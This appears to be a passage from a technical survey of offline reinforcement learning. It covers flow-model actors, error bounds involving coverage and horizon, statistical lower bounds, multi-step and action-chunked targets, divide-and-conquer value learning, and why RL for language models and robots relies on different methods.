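Several recent methods keep a penalty on the policy but use a flow model as the actor. A flow model turns random noise into an action in small steps, following directions it has learned from the data. Different noise can lead to different actions, so the policy can steer left or right of an obstacle without averaging the two.

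Generating each action from noise in several steps is slow. If an action takes ten steps, a batch of 256 transitions needs 2,560 network evaluations just to choose the next actions for the targets. *Moment Matching Q-Learning* (Liang, Liu and Zhang, 2026) trains the network to jump directly between any two points on the path from noise to action, so one or a few jumps are enough. The actor maximises the critic's estimate plus a term that keeps its actions distributed like the recorded ones. That term compares whole distributions, including their spread and shape, whereas TD3+BC measures only the distance to each recorded action.

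Liang and colleagues report offline scores comparable to those of existing methods with less computation, and better results than earlier methods when training continues online. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* combines a one-step flow policy with IQL's value estimates. The robot policy in the RankQ experiments was also a flow model, and Choi and Xu used a single step for each action, which more than halved the delay.

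A more flexible actor does not prevent the critic from diverging. Diffusion-QL, whose actor generates actions in a similar way, still diverged in the mazes under a weak penalty until Yue and colleagues normalised its critic.

### Value learning or policy extraction?

Most of these methods try to improve the value function. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024), Park and colleagues found that performance was often limited more by policy extraction (turning values into a policy) and by how well the policy handled unfamiliar states than by value learning.

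The PARS experiments allow a partial test, because the paper also added its reward scaling and normalisation to IQL. IQL still learned its policy by weighted imitation, so the second column reflects a better critic, and the last column a change to an actor that climbs the critic:

| Maze dataset | IQL | IQL with the new critic | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze, varied data | 66.5 | 83.0 | 89.9 |
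| Large maze | 45.4 | 60.4 | 84.8 |
| Largest maze | 13.3 | 36.6 | 66.4 |

Both changes helped. The critic accounted for most of the gain in the small maze, and the change of algorithm accounted for most of it in the two larger mazes. The comparison is confounded, because PARS also learns its values differently and uses more critics. Adding the penalty on infeasible actions to IQL made almost no difference, as expected, because IQL never evaluates such actions.

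The paper explains the remaining gap as Park and colleagues do. Weighted imitation gives almost no probability to actions outside the dataset, even when the critic correctly rates one of them highest. In the TD3+BC example, the best action was 0.6, but the data contained no actions above 0.5. An actor trained to maximise the critic's value under a moderate penalty can reach 0.6, which imitation cannot do.

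Other results show large gains from changing only the critic. Normalising Diffusion-QL's critic more than doubled its average maze score. Kim and Oh changed only the critic's target and raised CQL's locomotion total by 24%. When RankQ and CQL were each used to train the same robot policy on the same 200 attempts, the success rate at stacking cubes was 71% with RankQ and 8% with CQL.

Later work therefore supports Park and colleagues' finding that policy extraction matters, but it does not support a general claim that value learning has stopped being the bottleneck. Their finding applies best where the critic is already stable and reasonably accurate near the data. The problems of value learning and policy extraction also overlap when the actor follows the critic's gradient with respect to actions, because errors in that gradient misdirect the actor.

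Older evidence supports their point about unfamiliar states. In 2021, Fujimoto and Gu ran each finished policy for ten episodes. The worst episode was often far below the average for every offline method they tested, while policies trained online with TD3 varied little. TD3+BC's policy is deterministic, so random action choices could not explain the difference. They suspected that the policies generalised poorly to states they had never practised in. Offline performance also swung between tests near the end of training, so the result depended on when training stopped. An online user can go back to an earlier version or keep training, but an offline user has to deploy one policy without trying it first. The penalties and restrictions in this section act on actions in recorded states, so they do little directly to fix poor generalisation to unfamiliar ones.

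## How error grows with the horizon and with poor coverage

A critic that is stable and fits its training targets closely can still produce a bad policy, because small errors add up over the steps between an action and its reward. The total error depends on how long the task is and how well the data cover the states a policy can reach.

Few long episodes match the target policy, which is a problem for reweighting whole episodes but not for value functions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives an example with one state and two actions, in which the behaviour policy chooses between them with equal probability and the target policy always takes the same one. A thousand recorded steps contain about 500 examples of each action, enough to estimate both rewards. A value function can use all these examples because every episode passes through the same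 state.

### From a fitting error to a loss of reward

The standard analysis covers fitted Q-iteration, which completely refits the value function to a fixed set of Bellman targets, computes new targets from the result, and repeats. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) describes DQN with a slowly changing target network as an approximation of this procedure.

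Let ε be the root-mean-square error of one fit, which is the typical gap, over the data, between the new estimates and the exact Bellman update of the old ones. A coefficient C measures how poorly the data cover the state-action pairs that policies can reach. It is the largest ratio, over all policies, steps and pairs, between the probability that the policy reaches the pair at that step and the pair's share of the data. If a pair makes up a thousandth of the data and some policy has a one in ten chance of reaching it at some step, C is at least 100. If a reachable pair is missing from the data, C is infinite.

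The bound then follows in three steps:

1. A policy may visit badly fitted pairs up to C times as often as they occur in the data. The mean squared error over the pairs it visits can therefore be C times as large, and the root-mean-square error √C times as large.
2. Each round of fitting inherits γ times the previous error and adds up to √C ε. These errors add up to at most √C ε/(1 − γ), by the same geometric series as for repeated overestimates at unseen actions.
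3. At each step, the agent can pick the wrong action because its value is too high and the best action's value is too low, so the loss can be twice the error. Adding the discounted losses over all future steps contributes another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

After many rounds, this gives

best possible return − policy's return ≤ 2√C ε/(1 − γ)²

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, C = 16 and ε = 0.01. The bound is then 2 × 4 × 0.01/0.0001 = 800. Returns cannot exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative even though each fit is accurate to 0.01. With γ = 0.9 and the same C and ε, the bound is 8, and the maximum return is 10. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 at γ = 0.99, ε would have to be 0.0000125. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so reaching that ε would take 640,000 times as much data.

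The actual loss is usually much smaller than the bound. It would reach the bound only if the errors had the same sign along the policy's path and were concentrated in the state-action pairs the policy visits most. However, a policy that favors actions with overestimated values moves closer to this worst case.

C depends on the environment as well as the data. Chen and Jiang consider a tree in which every choice leads to a new state. With two actions and 20 levels, the tree has 1,048,576 leaves. For each leaf, some policy always reaches it, but no dataset can give every leaf more than about a millionth of its transitions, so C is at least a million even for the best dataset. If one leaf gives slightly more reward than the rest, no algorithm can find it reliably without sampling a large share of the leaves. But an environment can have infinitely many states and a small C. A robot may see a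 different camera image every time, but if the images come from only 100 locations and the robot has four actions, some dataset has a C of at most 400.

### Realisability and completeness

The bound is useful only if ε is small, which requires a value function that can represent its targets. In supervised learning, it is enough that the set of functions the program can choose from contains the right answer. The equivalent condition here, realisability, is that the set contains the optimal value function. The usual guarantee for fitted Q-iteration requires a stronger condition, Bellman completeness, which means that applying the Bellman operator to any function in the set gives another function in the set.

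The two-state example with estimates w and 2w satisfies realisability but not completeness. All rewards are 0, so w = 0 gives the true values. But the Bellman update of w = 1 gives 2γ in both states, and no weight produces two equal non-zero values. When both states are sampled equally, C is only 2, yet fitted iteration diverges for γ above 5/6.

Enlarging a set of functions can break completeness. For example, a set that contains only w = 0 is complete, but adding w = 1 makes it incomplete without affecting realisability. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) points out that a richer set can violate completeness more severely. A bigger network is therefore not necessarily safer, although the set of all possible functions, which a table can represent, is complete.

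Baird's residual-gradient method finds w = 0 in this example. Chen and Jiang conjectured that no algorithm could always succeed with only realisability and good coverage, but they were unable to prove it.

### Good features can still require exponentially many samples

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, study a weaker kind of coverage, in which the data cover the features rather than the states. The value function is linear with d weights, and the data spread evenly over all d feature directions, which would be ideal for ordinary regression. Wang and colleagues also assume that the features can represent the value function of every policy exactly.

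Their construction is easiest to follow with d = 8:

1. The task has H levels, each with four ordinary states and one special state.
2. In an ordinary state, action 1 leads to the special state of the next level, and action 2 leads to the ordinary state with the same number. A special state always leads to the next special state.
3. Each of the eight ordinary state-action pairs in a level has a feature of its own. The special state's features are half the sum of the four action-1 features. If those four actions have equal values, the special state is worth twice as much as each of them.
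4. The data contain all the ordinary pairs equally often, but no transition that starts from a special state.
5. The recorded rewards are all 0 until the last level, where they are +1 or −1. Their average is either exactly 0 or 1/2ᴴ. The special states also have rewards, chosen to keep all values exactly linear, but the data never include them.

The policy starts in the first special state. Value doubles with each level above the last reward, so the starting state's value is either 0 or 1. To find out which, an algorithm has to distinguish an average reward of 0 from one of 1/2ᴴ, which takes on the order of 4ᴴ samples. With 20 levels, the task has only 100 states but needs on the order of a trillion samples. For general d, the number of samples grows as (d/2)ᴴ.

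Ordinary least squares, applied backwards from the last level, gives estimates that are correct on average but far too noisy. The four action-1 estimates in a level all bootstrap from the same special state, so they share its error, which doubles in the special state above them. No other algorithm can do better, because the rewards in the last level are the only recorded data that differ between the two cases.

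The special states appear in the data only as next states, like the edge-of-reach states in simulated training, so C in the earlier bound is infinite. Data can therefore cover every feature direction and still leave out the states that determine a policy's value.

Wang and colleagues identify two conditions under which least squares works. The first is that no feature direction is much more heavily represented under the policy than in the data. Each level multiplies the error bound by a factor. A factor of 1.1 at each of 20 levels gives only 6.7, but in the example each factor is at least 4. The second condition is completeness for the policy under evaluation. Unlike an offline learner, an agent that can run new episodes can avoid the exponential dependence on the horizon by collecting returns under its current policy and fitting those.

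### Covering every reachable state is not enough either

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved Chen and Jiang's conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, C is at most 16 and the program has to choose between only two value functions, one of which is exactly right for every policy.

The agent makes a single decision that matters. Action 1 leads to state W, which pays a steady, moderate reward. Action 2 leads to a random member of a hidden group within a huge set of intermediate states. A state in the hidden group leads to X with probability α and otherwise to Y. The other intermediate states lead to Z with probability β and otherwise to Y. X pays 1 forever and Y pays nothing. The environment is one of two kinds:

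| | First kind | Second kind |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states in the hidden group | ½ | ¼ |
| α, the chance of X from the group | ¼ | ½ |
| β, the chance of Z from outside the group | ¾ | ½ |
| Value of action 1 at γ = 0.99 | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| Value of action 2 at γ = 0.99 | 24.5 | 49.0 |

The data sample all the intermediate states equally. In both kinds of environment, an eighth of the transitions from these states lead to X, three eighths to Z and half to Y. The reward at Z would reveal the answer, but no policy can reach Z, so the data can omit it without raising C.

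Only repeat visits to the same intermediate state can still distinguish the two kinds of environment. Two visits to the same random intermediate state both lead to X with probability 1/32 in the first kind and 1/16 in the second. But with a million intermediate states, the first repeat takes about 1,250 random draws on average. If the states are camera images, they may never repeat. Foster and colleagues prove that the required number of samples grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states.

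Completeness fails here because of the hidden group. In the first kind of environment, applying the Bellman operator to the value function for the second kind gives a value of 24.75 for states in the group and 74.25 for the others. A complete set would need functions that separate each possible hidden group from the remaining states.

Unusually, the problem here is that the data are too broad, which Foster and colleagues call over-coverage. If the data contained only reachable intermediate states, we could determine α directly from the fraction of transitions to X. They prove a second theorem for data that real policies could have collected, where the required number of samples grows with the smallest of three quantities: roughly the cube root of the number of states, 2^(C/32), and 2^(1/(1 − γ)). At C = 64, the lowest value the theorem covers, 2^(C/32) is only 4, so the theorem rules out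 very little. At C = 640, it is about a million.

Several stronger assumptions make learning possible again:

| Additional assumption | Why it helps |
|---|---|
| Completeness | fitted Q-iteration can represent its targets |
| Deterministic transitions | a program can minimise the Bellman error without a second sample |
| A set of environment models that includes the true one | the models can generate a suitable set of value functions |
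| Data that cover every possible next state, reachable or not | in the example, the data would have to include Z |

The first three come from Chen and Jiang's analysis, and the fourth from an algorithm that Xie and Jiang published in 2021. These lower bounds rule out any general guarantee based only on broad data and a network that can represent the right answer. They use deliberately difficult problems, though, and a robot's data may be much easier to learn from.

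### A billion transitions

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested whether enough varied data would solve four simulated tasks, as it should if poor coverage were the only obstacle. The tasks were a humanoid robot crossing a giant maze, a robot arm solving two button puzzles, and an arm rearranging eight cubes. The agent received a goal and had to reach it in as few steps as possible. Scripts that moved the robot around, pressed buttons or placed cubes at random generated up to a billion transitions per task.

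To limit other difficulties, they gave the agent the exact state instead of images and dropped goals that might require generalising beyond the data. The same methods could solve versions with fewer objects using data from the same scripts, which suggests that coverage was adequate.

Park and colleagues tried four standard methods, including IQL and SAC+BC (soft actor-critic with an imitation penalty). None solved all the tasks, even with a billion transitions, and all four failed completely on the eight-cube task. The researchers then enlarged SAC+BC's networks up to 35-fold, to 591 million parameters, which took eight days to train. This helped on some tasks but did not solve the eight-cube one. Changing the architecture, learning rate, batch size or number of critics did not produce a broad improvement either.

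Value errors may not have caused every failure. One of the four methods imitated the data without a value function, and it also failed on the cubes. Splitting the imitation policy into one part that proposes a subgoal and another that acts to reach it was enough to score above zero, so at least part of the difficulty of the hardest task was representing a long plan as a single policy. On the humanoid maze, the evidence points more toward value learning as the cause, because a contrastive method without TD learning did much better there.

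### The combination lock

A simpler experiment separates value errors from these other problems. The environment is a row of H states, each with two actions. The correct action moves the agent forward one state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches the end. Park and colleagues trained DQN with one-step and 64-step targets on versions with 256 to 4,096 states, using data that covered each environment uniformly.

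As the locks got longer, one-step DQN's performance fell faster. The two versions had similar TD errors, but the one-step version's values were much further from the true values, and this gap grew with distance from the end of the lock. A bigger network, a lower learning rate or slower target updates helped little.

Similar TD errors can go with very different value errors because errors add up across backups. This test has no discounting, so earlier errors do not fade. If every backup has a TD error of 0.1 in the same direction, one-step targets leave the estimate at the start of a 4,096-state lock off by about 410. With 64-step targets, crossing the lock takes only 64 backups, so the estimate is off by 6.4.

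Multi-step targets improved SAC+BC's final performance on many of the robot tasks with no change in network size. Park and colleagues also built SHARSA, which shortens both the value function's horizon and the policy's. One network proposes several target states n steps ahead, a value function trained by multi-step Sarsa picks the best, and a second policy imitates the recorded actions that lead there. SHARSA and a variant of it were the only methods with non-trivial success on all four tasks, though neither mastered all of them.

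These results qualify the 2024 finding that turning values into a policy is often the main bottleneck in offline learning. That study used smaller datasets and less demanding tasks. With nearly unlimited data and more expressive policies, the length of the task becomes a separate obstacle.

### The bias in multi-step targets

Multi-step targets reduce bootstrapping error but add bias from the logged actions. Suppose that in state A, going left ends the episode with a reward of 0.5. Going right leads to B, where one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. In the log, agents at B chose the better action only 30% of the time. With γ = 1, a one-step target uses the best action at B and correctly values going right at 1. The two-step returns average 0.3, so a learner trained on them goes left. More data from the same agents would only bring its estimate closer to 0.3.

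This bias gets worse with longer returns. If the logged policy makes a mistake in one step out of a hundred, only 53% of its 64-step segments are free of mistakes. The combination-lock experiment avoided the bias because its data gave both versions of DQN the same optimal values. SHARSA similarly assumes that short recorded segments are close to optimal.

*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects more generally that an optimal policy and a worse one can look identical to an algorithm that learns only from segments of fixed length, even in a simple deterministic environment with unlimited data. The paper accepts that shorter horizons often help in practice.

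Several recent methods reduce the bias by rating sequences of actions, called chunks. In the example, the critic gives "right, then the better action" a value of 1 and "right, then the worse action" a value of 0, so taking the maximum selects the good plan. *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) describes such multi-step targets as unbiased and combines them with a higher-level policy that chooses subgoals.

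That description holds if transitions are deterministic. Suppose instead that B shows heads or tails at random, and the logged agent always names the side it sees and earns 1. The recorded sequences "right, heads" and "right, tails" both average 1, but an agent that commits to either one in advance averages only ½. Longer chunks also create more possible sequences for the critic to evaluate, most of which are missing from the data.

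*Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) uses long chunks for the critic and shorter ones for the policy, which lets the agent react more often. With a billion transitions, the best success rate in its comparison on the eight-cube task was 34%, a large improvement on complete failure but still far from solving the task.

Multi-step targets alone also often fail on smaller tasks. *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested an n-step method on 25 tasks. The method's average success rate was 27% after offline training and 57% after further online training. After offline training, it succeeded 99% of the time on the easiest puzzles but only 1% of the time with three cubes, where online training did not help.

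### Divide and conquer

Using 64-step targets divides the number of backups by 64, but that number still grows in proportion to the length of the task. In the post *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, Seohong Park therefore describes most current ways of shortening the horizon as constant-factor improvements.

Goal-reaching tasks allow a different approach, in which the value of a long route is computed from the values of shorter ones. If a goal is 1,024 steps away, its value can be γ¹⁰²⁴. A state halfway there splits the route into two parts worth γ⁵¹² each, and multiplying the two values gives the value of the whole route. *Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) turns this into an update rule. In the best case, the number of successive updates needed grows with the logarithm of the distance. The method outperformed earlier offline algorithms on difficult long-horizon tasks.

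Transitive RL splits routes at random points, so one part can be nearly as long as the whole. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) always splits recorded segments in the middle and trains on the short pieces first. Because each split halves the length, a segment of 1,024 steps needs only ten levels of combination.

Divide and conquer uses fewer levels than one-step backups, but whether this reduces error depends on the kind of error the network makes. Suppose the program estimates the length of a 1,024-step route by joining two halves at each of ten levels. If every fit adds 0.1 steps, the total error is about 102 steps, the same as with one-step backups, because each combined route includes the errors of both halves. If every fit instead makes the distance 0.1% too long, divide and conquer gives an estimate of about 1,034 steps, while one-step backups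 give about 1,785.

Even accurate values may not be enough when the goal is far away. At γ = 0.99 and 500 steps from the goal, moving one step closer raises the value by only about 0.00007, so a small error can hide which action is better. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) distinguishes this problem from bias in the values, and adds a third, that the actor becomes less sensitive to the goal as the horizon grows. One method in its tests succeeded 73% of the time in a medium-sized humanoid maze, 21% in a large one and 3% in a giant one. (Larger mazes are harder in other ways too.)

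A program can also learn a model of the environment and practise on fresh data simulated with it. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) has the model predict the result of a whole chunk of actions at once. With ten actions per chunk, a 100-step simulation needs ten predictions instead of 100, so errors have fewer chances to build up.

### Language models and robots

The largest successes of reinforcement learning mostly don't rely on long chains of bootstrapped estimates from old data. According to Park's post, variants of PPO and GRPO dominate reinforcement learning for language models. These methods train the model on answers it has just produced, and may reuse a batch for a few updates before discarding it. Park knows of no real-world success of one-step TD learning on a similar scale.

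GRPO has no critic. It samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two of eight answers to a maths problem are correct and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0, the average is 0.25. The correct answers are 0.75 above average, and the others are 0.25 below. The usual version also divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The reward comes from the finished answer, so no error can pass from one value estimate to another.

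PPO usually trains a critic and can bootstrap from it. But the critic evaluates the current policy on recent data, and its targets typically mix returns of many lengths. According to Park, such methods handle long horizons more easily than Q-learning, but their estimates are noisier. These methods also need a constant supply of new episodes, which is practical when an episode is a piece of text.

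Park estimates that a real robot would take more than several months to collect as many samples as reinforcement learning uses on a language model, and someone would have to be there to reset it. Off-policy learning, which can reuse old data, has taught a four-legged robot to walk in 20 minutes. Roboticists therefore have a strong incentive to reuse data, and bootstrapped critics are more common in robotics.

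*ROVE*, the humanoid-robot method from 2026, first trains its critic on the returns of complete episodes, recorded from robots and people doing many tasks. It then adapts the critic to a particular task using multi-step targets that bootstrap once per chunk of actions. The critic evaluates states rather than actions, so it never evaluates an action missing from the data.

Full returns average over successful and failed attempts, which motivated the switch to bootstrapping. On a held-out recording of the robot failing to erase a whiteboard and then recovering, the critic trained on full returns gave noisy values, while the bootstrapped critic's values clearly showed the failure and the recovery. This is only one recording, so it is weak evidence that bootstrapping works better in general.

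FlashSAC and RankQ, two other robot methods from 2026, use stored data to train critics that rate individual actions, so they still need protection against feedback and extrapolation errors.
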